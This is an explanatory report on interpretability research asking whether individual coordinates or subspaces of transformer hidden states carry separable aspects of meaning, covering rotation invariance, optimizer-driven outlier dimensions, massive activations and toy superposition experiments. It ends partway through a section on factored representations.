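# Do Individual Dimensions or Feature Groups in a Transformer Hidden State Carry Separable Semantic Aspects?

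## What it would mean for part of a hidden state to carry one aspect of meaning

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. A token's hidden state is the list the model holds for that token after a given layer. The length of this list, usually written d, is fixed for each model. It is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,560 in Gemma 4 E4B, two of the open models examined in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026).

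The hidden state for a word like "walked" has to support predictions that depend on the word's tense, topic, grammatical role and much else. Different numbers in the hidden state might encode different aspects of meaning, or every number might help encode all of them. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings. If each aspect had its own numbers, a researcher could inspect or correct one aspect without having to study the whole hidden state.

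### How layers use the hidden state

Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, processes each token on its own. Both take the hidden state as input and add their output back to it. For the Qwen-2.5 models, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out the steps, which for a state h entering a layer amount to:

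a = Attention(norm(h)), then h′ = h + a

m = MLP(norm(h′)), then h″ = h′ + m

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size, and h″ passes to the next layer. Each step adds to the old state rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and every output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, and "writes" by multiplying its result by another learned matrix and adding the product to the stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

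A vector recorded after a layer is therefore the full state passed onward, not just that layer's contribution. Finding tense in the hidden state at layer 20 does not mean that layer 20 computed it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) makes this distinction explicit for its own measurements. Not every design uses a single running sum, and one tested in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) keeps four residual streams in parallel.

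### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

"Part of a hidden state" can mean several things. A coordinate is one of the d numbers as the model stores them, and a coordinate set is a chosen group of coordinates, such as the first 64. A direction is any unit vector in the space. Reading a hidden state along a direction means multiplying each coordinate by the matching entry of the unit vector and adding the results, so for a typical direction the sum depends a little on every coordinate. A coordinate axis is the special case in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

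A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a few directions. Any set of coordinates defines a subspace, but most subspaces don't correspond to a set of coordinates. Subspaces matter for properties with many possible values. For example, the countries a city could be in are mutually exclusive and form a feature group, whose members may share a subspace of several directions.

Many papers call a coordinate a "dimension" or a "neuron". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, such as the units of an MLP. They call such a set of axes a privileged basis. They say the residual stream lacks one, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

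### Where model designs assume internal structure

This report examines the assumption that a hidden state has parts with different contents, and is not a single code whose meaning appears only in the whole pattern. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a version of this idea decomposability. A representation is decomposable if we can describe it in terms of features (properties of the input that the model represents) whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. A second property, linearity, holds when each feature corresponds to a direction. Elhage and colleagues present both properties as hypotheses that they expect to hold widely.

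Some model designs build on a similar idea. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Multi-Head Mixture-of-Experts*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) also split each token's vector into sub-vectors, which the router can send to different experts. They reason that a token may have several meanings, as polysemous words do, and that different sub-vectors can capture different ones. With eight experts and vectors of 768 numbers split four ways, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on English text fell from 14.82 to 12.72.

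It is less clear whether the sub-vectors hold different meanings. Wu and colleagues found that the sub-vectors of polysemous words and false cognates went to more distinct experts than those of other words. This suggests that the sub-vectors of such words differ more from one another, but the number of experts doesn't show what each sub-vector contains. The improvement in perplexity could also come from using more of the experts, even if the sub-vectors had no distinct meanings. In one comparison with 32 experts per layer, splitting raised the share of experts in use from 8.33% to 90.71%.

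The design also multiplies the hidden state by a learned d × d matrix before splitting it, so each sub-vector is a mixture of all d coordinates. When Wu and colleagues removed this matrix and the one that recombines the pieces, perplexity was 13.97, and the model kept less than half of the full gain. A follow-up paper, *MH-MoE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested the two matrices separately and found that the one before the split mattered more: perplexity was 11.97 with neither, 11.84 with only the recombining matrix, 11.74 with only the initial one, and 11.60 with both. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (Cui, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection and split for a purpose unrelated to meaning, which is to reduce communication between processors during training.

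The precedent for all of these designs is multi-head attention, in which several attention "heads" work in parallel on smaller vectors. Each head k multiplies the whole hidden state h by its own learned matrices to obtain its query, key and value vectors (hW_k^Q, hW_k^K and hW_k^V), and the division into heads exists only after that multiplication. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a hidden state of 2,880 numbers and 64 query heads of 64 numbers each. The heads require 4,096 numbers in total, so they cannot be separate slices of the hidden state. Specialized heads may therefore be evidence about which subspaces a model uses, but not about the individual coordinates of its hidden state.

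A few designs do divide the hidden state. Lamb, He and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*, describe the usual hidden state as "monolithic" and argue that ordinary training blends unrelated factors, because keeping them apart would require a large fraction of the weights to be exactly zero. They instead split the hidden state into blocks that have their own parameters and exchange information only through a small attention step. They trained a two-block version on images that joined a handwritten digit to an unrelated photograph. One block became active only on the digit side and the other only on the photograph side. This split separates regions of an image rather than aspects of a single token.

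*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) provides a more direct case. Its model has no separate router and instead uses a fixed set of hidden-state coordinates as the scores for choosing experts. With eight experts and 768 coordinates, it scored 39.0% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, against 38.5% for a learned router and 32.8% for random routing. Eight coordinates chosen at random in each layer before training worked about as well as the last eight, scoring 39.6%. Training can evidently place a given kind of information in particular coordinates when another component reads exactly those coordinates. The choice of coordinates seems arbitrary. In an ordinary transformer, the attention and MLP matrices don't require information to be in particular coordinates.

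Ordinary routers, by contrast, pick out a subspace. Because a standard router is linear, *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) can divide each hidden state into two perpendicular components, one that affects the router's scores and one that cannot. The same division is possible wherever a layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs. The algebra does not guarantee that the resulting subspace has a coherent meaning, so that has to be tested empirically.

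Theoretical work sometimes assumes the separation. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reserves one block of coordinates for template tokens and another for dictionary tokens. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses a "disentangled" transformer that appends each layer's output to the hidden state instead of adding it, which keeps contributions separate but more than doubles the vector's length with every layer. These constructions show that a transformer could separate information this way, but not whether trained transformers do.

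### Three senses of "separable"

Researchers who ask whether an aspect of meaning is separable may have any of three things in mind.

An aspect is *readable* from a part if one can recover it from that part alone. The usual test is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a hidden state or part of one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it.

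A part is *independent* if it shares little information with the other parts, so that its value is almost no help in predicting theirs. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much information two parts share. It depends on the text as well as the model, because properties that occur together in language tend to produce parts that vary together.

An aspect is *separately changeable* if altering the part changes that aspect of the model's behavior and no other. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces all or part of a hidden state with its value from another input to see how the output changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, turns this into two scores. Suppose a researcher copies the part thought to hold a city's continent from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the model, asked for the continent,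 now gives Tokyo's. The Iso score is the share in which its answers about other attributes, such as language, remain those for Paris. Perfect scores on both may be unattainable for some pairs of attributes. Country entails continent, for instance, so changing Paris's country to Japan may also change its continent to Asia.

### An example with two coordinates

A very small case shows how much depends on the choice of part. Let a word have a tense t (+1 for past, −1 for present) and a number n (+1 for plural, −1 for singular), with all four combinations equally common. Suppose that the model stores each word in two coordinates as

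h = t(1, 1)/√2 + n(1, −1)/√2

which gives four possible hidden states:

| Tense t | Number n | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

When the first coordinate is √2, the word is in the past tense, and when it is −√2, the word is in the present tense. In the remaining half of cases it is 0, which doesn't indicate the tense, so the best guess from this coordinate alone is right 75% of the time. The second coordinate predicts tense equally well, and both predict number with the same accuracy. A probing study might report that each coordinate "encodes" tense, which would be true in a weak sense but rather misleading.

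The coordinates also fail the other two tests. Their correlation is zero, yet they share one bit of information, since one of them is 0 exactly when the other is not. Copying the first coordinate from a (−, −) word into a (+, +) word changes (√2, 0) into (−√2, 0), which flips both tense and number. Copying it from a (+, −) word into the same (+, +) word gives (0, 0), which does not correspond to any word.

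Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = t and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = −n. Each one always predicts its own property, the two share no information, and changing one doesn't affect the other's property. The hidden states themselves are unchanged. So even if the stored coordinates don't separate two aspects, some other set of directions might.

After the rotation all three senses hold together, but that is a feature of this example. In general, even two of them do not guarantee the third:

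- **Readable and independent, but not separately changeable.** Suppose that the model stores (n, tn) and later layers recover tense by multiplying the two coordinates. The coordinates are independent, and the first reveals number perfectly. Flipping the first, however, changes tense as well as number.
- **Independent and separately changeable, but not readable.** In the same code, flipping the second coordinate changes only tense, although a probe that sees this coordinate alone can do no better than chance.
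- **Readable and separately changeable, but not independent.** Suppose that the model stores (t, n), in a language where t and n agree three-quarters of the time. Each coordinate reveals and controls only its own property, but the two share about 0.19 bits.

The second case depends on what counts as a successful change. Copying that coordinate from another word always leaves number unchanged, but it transfers the other word's tense only when the two words agree in number, so its Cause score would be one half. A perfect Cause score implies that the rest of the model can compute the aspect from the part, even if a simple probe cannot.

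A real hidden state may represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. Adding a third property g to the example along the direction (1, 0) would change the tense reading from t to t + 0.71g, and no rotation could give each of the three properties its own axis. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds hidden states from a few active entries, or latents, in a large learned dictionary of directions. The one that Huang and colleagues trained for *RAVEL* has 16,384 latents for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The rebuilt vector is only an approximation, and the larger its error, the less a finding about the latents reveals about the model.

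## Whether single coordinates are special: rotation, the optimizer and outlier dimensions

In the two-coordinate example above, rotating the axes by 45 degrees separated tense from number. The architecture gives almost no reason to expect the stored axes of a real hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates, to separate such features better than rotated axes would. Training nevertheless gives some coordinates far larger values than the rest, and researchers have spent several years working out why this happens and what those coordinates do.

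### The rotation argument

Let R be a rotation of the d-dimensional space, that is, a d × d matrix with RᵀR = I. Given any trained transformer, one can build a second one that holds Rh wherever the first holds h and that makes the same predictions. The construction has three steps:

1. Multiply every matrix that writes to the hidden state by R. A block that used to add W_out z now adds RW_out z, so the new sum is Rh + RW_out z = R(h + W_out z). The table of initial token vectors changes in the same way.
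2. Fold the normalization gains into the weights. RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, divides h by its root-mean-square value, rms(h), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains and W_in is the matrix that reads the result, then W_in(Gh/rms(h)) = (W_inG)h/rms(h). The product W_inG can therefore replace W_in, and the separate gains disappear.
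3. Multiply every reading matrix on the right by Rᵀ. Rotation preserves lengths, so rms(Rh) = rms(h), and the block receives W_inGRᵀ(Rh)/rms(Rh) = W_inGh/rms(h), exactly as before.

Every query, key, value and MLP input is the same in the two models, but each coordinate of the second model is a mixture of the first model's coordinates. If coordinate 17 represented past tense in the first model, it generally would not in the second, and no test of the models' behavior could distinguish the two. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) states the argument for any invertible matrix, but with normalization it holds only for matrices that preserve length.

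The second step has a small exception. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which rotations work if the gains stay where they are. RGRᵀ must then be diagonal, and when the gains differ between coordinates, only matrices that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs satisfy this. In five public models, Sweeney found no two coordinates with the same gains in every normalization layer. LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it permits only reordering and flipping all the signs together. The gains therefore tie the stored parameters to particular axes, but not the function the model computes. Even then, a coordinate's index is arbitrary, and with RMSNorm so is its sign, which matters for methods that read concepts from signs.

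Neurons inside an MLP can be reordered but not mixed freely, so individual neurons are special in a way that coordinates of the hidden state are not. An MLP computes W_out σ(W_in x), where the nonlinear function σ acts on each unit separately. Suppose that σ replaces negative numbers with 0 and that two units receive (1, −1). Their outputs are (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, they become (0, −√2) and the outputs are (0, 0), from which no later rotation can recover (1, 0).

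### Evidence that training favors the stored axes

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. This is surprising given the rotation argument. A feature that points in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, which is less than 3% when d is 1,280, so large features should spread out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah followed up on his finding in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a batch of about 131,000 tokens, and found 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions in a typical layer.

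Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d numbers x₁, …, x_d in one hidden state, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a vector of 1,280 numbers, only one of them nonzero, has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280.

Without a privileged basis, each feature should point in a random direction, and the kurtosis of a hidden state's coordinates should be about 3. Drawing d numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling them gives a random direction, so a feature's contributions to the coordinates look like a normal sample. The hidden state adds up many such contributions, and a sum of normal variables is itself normal. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore implies a privileged basis. However, a model with a privileged basis could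 also have a kurtosis of 3 if the values of its features were normally distributed.

The kurtosis of the trained model's hidden states was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated them.

They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since it treats coordinates individually. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. They also considered rounding error, because a computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. But when they rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model, its loss of about 3.02 changed much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. This is evidence against rounding error, and it also confirms the rotation argument on a working model.

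Rounding could still have affected training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- The "shared rotation" model applied one rotation whenever a layer read from the hidden state and the inverse rotation whenever a layer wrote to it. The hidden state then had a kurtosis of about 3, but the rotated vectors that the layers received had tails about as heavy as the original model's.
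- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. The hidden state again had a kurtosis of about 3, and the vectors that the layers received had only slight tails, mostly in early layers.

Both models ended with essentially the same loss as the original, so a transformer does not need special coordinates to work well. The outliers seem to follow the axes of the weight matrices, and become large only when many layers share those axes. This suggests the cause is a part of training that handles each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), but said another mechanism might contribute.

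For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, leaving aside a small constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes it by −ηg, where g is the current gradient. Rotating the parameters, training with SGD and then undoing the rotation gives the same result as training without the rotation. This isn't true of Adam, because the length of its step depends on the gradient's direction relative to the axes along which the weights are stored. On Adam's first step, for example, m/√v is the sign of each weight's gradient, so a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of length η, while an equally steep gradient of (0.71, 0.71) produces a step of length 1.41η.

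### Training with and without Adam

A direct test is to train the same model with different optimizers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 in *From Attention to Activation*. To remove other possible causes, they used a single normalization gain and a modified attention formula, softmax-1, which lets an attention head give little weight to every token.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
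|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, which like Adam divides by √v, also produced heavy tails, while SGD produced almost none. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, and the one with momentum reached the best perplexity in the table, so poor training alone doesn't explain the lack of outliers. OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, gives the most informative comparison because it differs from Adam only in the axes in which it computes the averages. It rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the result back. This removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity.

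*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) makes a similar comparison in a six-layer image classifier, where SGD learned as quickly as Adam but produced smaller outliers. Park and colleagues replaced Adam and trained a much larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026).

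Adam only partly explains the outliers. When Kaul and colleagues gave the OrthoAdam model a separate normalization gain for each coordinate, as most models have, its kurtosis rose to 380.9, higher than the 230.4 they measured for Adam with the same kind of gains. Going back to ordinary attention also brought the outliers back, with a kurtosis of 323.0.

In longer runs with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of GPT-2's hidden states from 141.5 to 20.2 for tokens after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 for the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, changing the optimizer alone made almost no difference (170.0 and 169.5 for later tokens). Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of outliers. Their results seem to support the slightly weaker claim that Adam can create outliers by itself, but removing them may also require changes to attention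 and normalization.

### What outlier dimensions do in the last layer

None of this explains whether outlier dimensions have a function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and predicted the next token. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median absolute value was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. The paper then compared setting the outlier dimensions to zero with setting all the other dimensions to zero.

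| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model (%) | Outliers set to zero (%) | Only outliers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
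| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. So in the first five models, less than 1% of the coordinates account for a loss of 5 to 18 points.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions favor frequent words, which may explain these results. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. Without them, it produced 11,116 distinct tokens, up from 7,504, and chose common words less often. Favoring frequent words is a sensible default because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

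A model's score for a token is the sum of each coordinate's value times the token's weight for that coordinate. Macocco and colleagues split this sum into the part from outlier dimensions and the part from all other coordinates. In passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score for "the", roughly as much as when the model did predict "the". The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates added even more to the score for "States". The outlier dimensions act much like a constant, which the other coordinates outweigh when the context favors a rarer word.

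This account does not cover every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores, and removing them barely matters. StableLM-2-12B loses 19 points without them but predicts fewer distinct tokens rather than more. Macocco and colleagues also note that an earlier study of BERT found the opposite effect, where removing extreme coordinates led to more frequent words.

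During training, Pythia-12B learned to favor frequent words before it had specific coordinates for doing so. At step 500 it had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted words like "the" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, 11 of which were still outliers at the end of training.

### Massive activations

Massive activations also involve a few coordinates with extreme values, but they occur only on particular tokens, usually the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. A common definition requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations typically occur in the middle layers, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of the models they studied.

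*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these extreme values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks strongly amplify any vector close to a certain direction and write the result to a few coordinates. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector toward that direction. The extreme values then stay in the running sum until one or more late blocks add values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and MLP blocks in total, block 14 creates the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

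A token's meaning has little effect on whether it produces massive activations. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position, and more than 98% of them produced massive activations in each of seven models. The same items rarely did so elsewhere in a text. Normalization shrinks the other coordinates relative to the extreme ones, so tokens with massive activations end up with nearly identical vectors. The model can use such a vector as an "attention sink", a place for attention heads to put weight when no other token is relevant.

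Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether massive activations are necessary. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, but the attention sinks remained. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

Which coordinates are largest at the sink seems to be a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed closely, the largest coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Within a run, they also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text.

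The same study shows how Adam keeps such coordinates large. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, so a coordinate stays large only if the gradients push its weights up at least as fast. In Pythia-410M, the raw push was about 0.0001, compared with a decay coefficient of 0.01. Adam divides by √v, which amplifies small but persistent gradients. After this division, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survived and others collapsed.

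The surviving coordinates do not have separate functions either. Partway through training, zeroing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but zeroing the top three together reduced it by 0.08, more than the sum of their individual effects.

### Why unusual values do not imply separate meanings

A coordinate that training makes special need not stand for anything. For example, if hidden states have 1,280 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, adding 100 to the first coordinate for every input raises the kurtosis across coordinates from 3 to about 1,000. But the added 100 is the same for every text, so it carries no information about tense, topic or anything else that differs between texts.

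The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose each of the 1,280 coordinates stored only one property of the text, and the values of these properties were independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The coordinates would separate the properties perfectly, but the kurtosis would be 3.

Real outliers are closer to the first case. Massive activations depend mainly on a token's position, and last-layer outlier dimensions supply a nearly constant preference for common words. This preference is the best candidate for an aspect carried by particular coordinates, since removing those coordinates changes it in a predictable direction. But it takes a dozen or more coordinates to produce, and it is a property of the language as a whole, not of the text being processed. Removing the coordinates also lowers accuracy by several points, so it is hard to say that only the preference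 has changed.

The largest values also don't show where ordinary linguistic information is. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a very small number of directions accounted for over 90% of the variance. Across the English models they tested, linear probes still identified a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, with roughly 0.9 accuracy or higher at every depth. These probes used the whole hidden state, so they don't show which coordinates held the inflection, but a coordinate's share of the variance is evidently a poor guide to its importance for grammar.

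Directions with a known role can also lie mostly outside the outlier dimensions. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a direction that affects when units in the MLP layers switch on. The 20 largest last-layer outlier coordinates account for 10–23% of its squared length, well above the 0.8% expected if it were spread evenly, but more than three-quarters is in other coordinates.

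*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work established that training creates a privileged basis, but not what kind of direction that basis selects. Kurtosis cannot answer this for the thousands of coordinates with ordinary values. That requires testing whether stored coordinates separate properties better than randomly rotated ones, which researchers have since done in GPT-2.

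## Experiments with known hidden factors: when separate subspaces form

Nobody has a complete list of the properties that GPT-2 or any other language model represents, so it is hard to check whether the model represents them separately. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. They can then compare the representation that training produces with what a separated one would look like. Separate subspaces form in these experiments, and the conditions that produce them are fairly clear.

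### Why sparse features can share directions

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* is about the simplest one that can show superposition. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction in which h stores feature i. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature by its importance I_i.

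Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of this linear version as roughly

Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_i · W_j)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second sum is interference, the error from directions that are not perpendicular. The linear network does best by storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest.

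The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with W = (1, −1). If x = (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns them into (0.8, 0), which equals x. The code fails only when both features are active. For example, x = (0.8, 0.8) gives h = 0 and an output of (0, 0). If the features are independent, both are active in 25% of inputs when each is active half the time, but in only 0.25% when each is active 5% of the time.

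Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored two of them at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features at neighboring corners interfere positively, but a slightly negative bias can cancel small amounts of this interference.

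Perpendicular subspaces appear even when the features do not fall into groups. In a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, all features were equally important, equally sparse and independent of one another. Training still arranged many of them in small sets, such as opposite pairs and triangles, with each set in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another, so these sets could not reflect similarity in meaning. Finding perpendicular subspaces in a network therefore does not by itself show that each one carries a distinct aspect.

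### Exclusive features share a subspace

The arrangement becomes more predictable when some features tend to occur together and others exclude each other. Suppose two directions have length 1 and W_i · W_j = c, where c is negative, and there are no biases. If only feature i is active, the reading of feature j is cx_i, which the ReLU sets to zero. If both are active, the readings are x_i + cx_j and x_j + cx_i, and both are too low. The overlap therefore causes errors only when both features are active, so the average error from it depends on how often they occur together.

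Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with two pairs of features in two dimensions. The network placed the features in a pair at right angles when they always appeared together, and in opposite directions when they never did.

In a test with three pairs of features, the two features in each pair always appeared together. There was not enough room to place partners at right angles, so the network placed them side by side. This arrangement held when the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time. When they were active 25% to 50% of the time, the network merged each pair into a single direction that stored the sum of the two features and discarded their difference. Two aspects of meaning that almost always occur together might therefore have no separate representations.

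Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, extend the idea from pairs to large groups. They argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, and that it is common in language. For instance, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token.

In the main experiment, 40 features formed two groups of 20, and the network had 12 coordinates. Each group was inactive 25% of the time. Otherwise, exactly one of its features was active, with a random value between 0 and 1. After training, directions within a group overlapped, but every direction in one group was perpendicular to every direction in the other. Each group occupied 5 dimensions, so the two filled 10 of the 12. The network's reconstruction missed only 5.9% of the input's variance.

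The two groups form separate subspaces even though any given pair of features from different groups is active together in only 0.14% of inputs. But when one group is active, the other is also active 75% of the time, so overlap between the subspaces would cause errors in more than half of all inputs.

Huang and Hahn then varied the conditions:

| Sizes of groups | Coordinates | Chance that a group is inactive | Result |
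|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | Groups perpendicular |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | Groups overlap slightly |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | The two groups of 15 share directions |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | Groups mostly perpendicular |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | Features within a group also move toward right angles |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | Groups mostly perpendicular |

When each group was inactive 75% of the time, both were active in only about 6% of inputs, and the pressure to separate them weakened. By the same logic, a language model might use one subspace for two aspects that rarely matter in the same text, such as the opening of a chess game and the key of a piece of music. A researcher who studied only chess texts would label that subspace too narrowly.

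These results motivate neighbor distance minimization, Huang and Hahn's method for finding subspaces without labels. However, the toy network has an easier task than a language model, because it receives the features as separate inputs and only has to copy them, while a language model has to learn them from a stream of tokens.

### A transformer trained on five hidden factors

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers discover factors that the tokens don't reveal. The data comes from five random processes. Each process emits one symbol per step, and the five symbols together determine one token. Three processes have three possible symbols and two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a marker for the start of a sequence. The transformer sees only the token's number, and nothing indicates that it stands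 for five symbols.

Three of the processes are copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. The remaining two processes, called Bloch Walk, cannot be described with a finite number of hidden states, but three numbers are enough to summarize the information in each one's past symbols about its future symbols.

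Predicting the next token well requires tracking what the earlier tokens imply about each process. Shai and colleagues call the summary of this information the predictive vector. For Mess3, it is a list of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Before any symbols appear, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After one 0 it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and after a second 0 it is about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

There are two natural ways to store this information for all five processes:

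- **A joint code** tracks every combination of hidden states. Five factors with three-dimensional latent spaces have a combined space of 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the predictive vector can vary in 243 − 1 = 242 of them.
- **A factored code** tracks each process separately. Each predictive vector has three entries and one constraint, so it varies in 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions. Five of them need 5 × 2 = 10.

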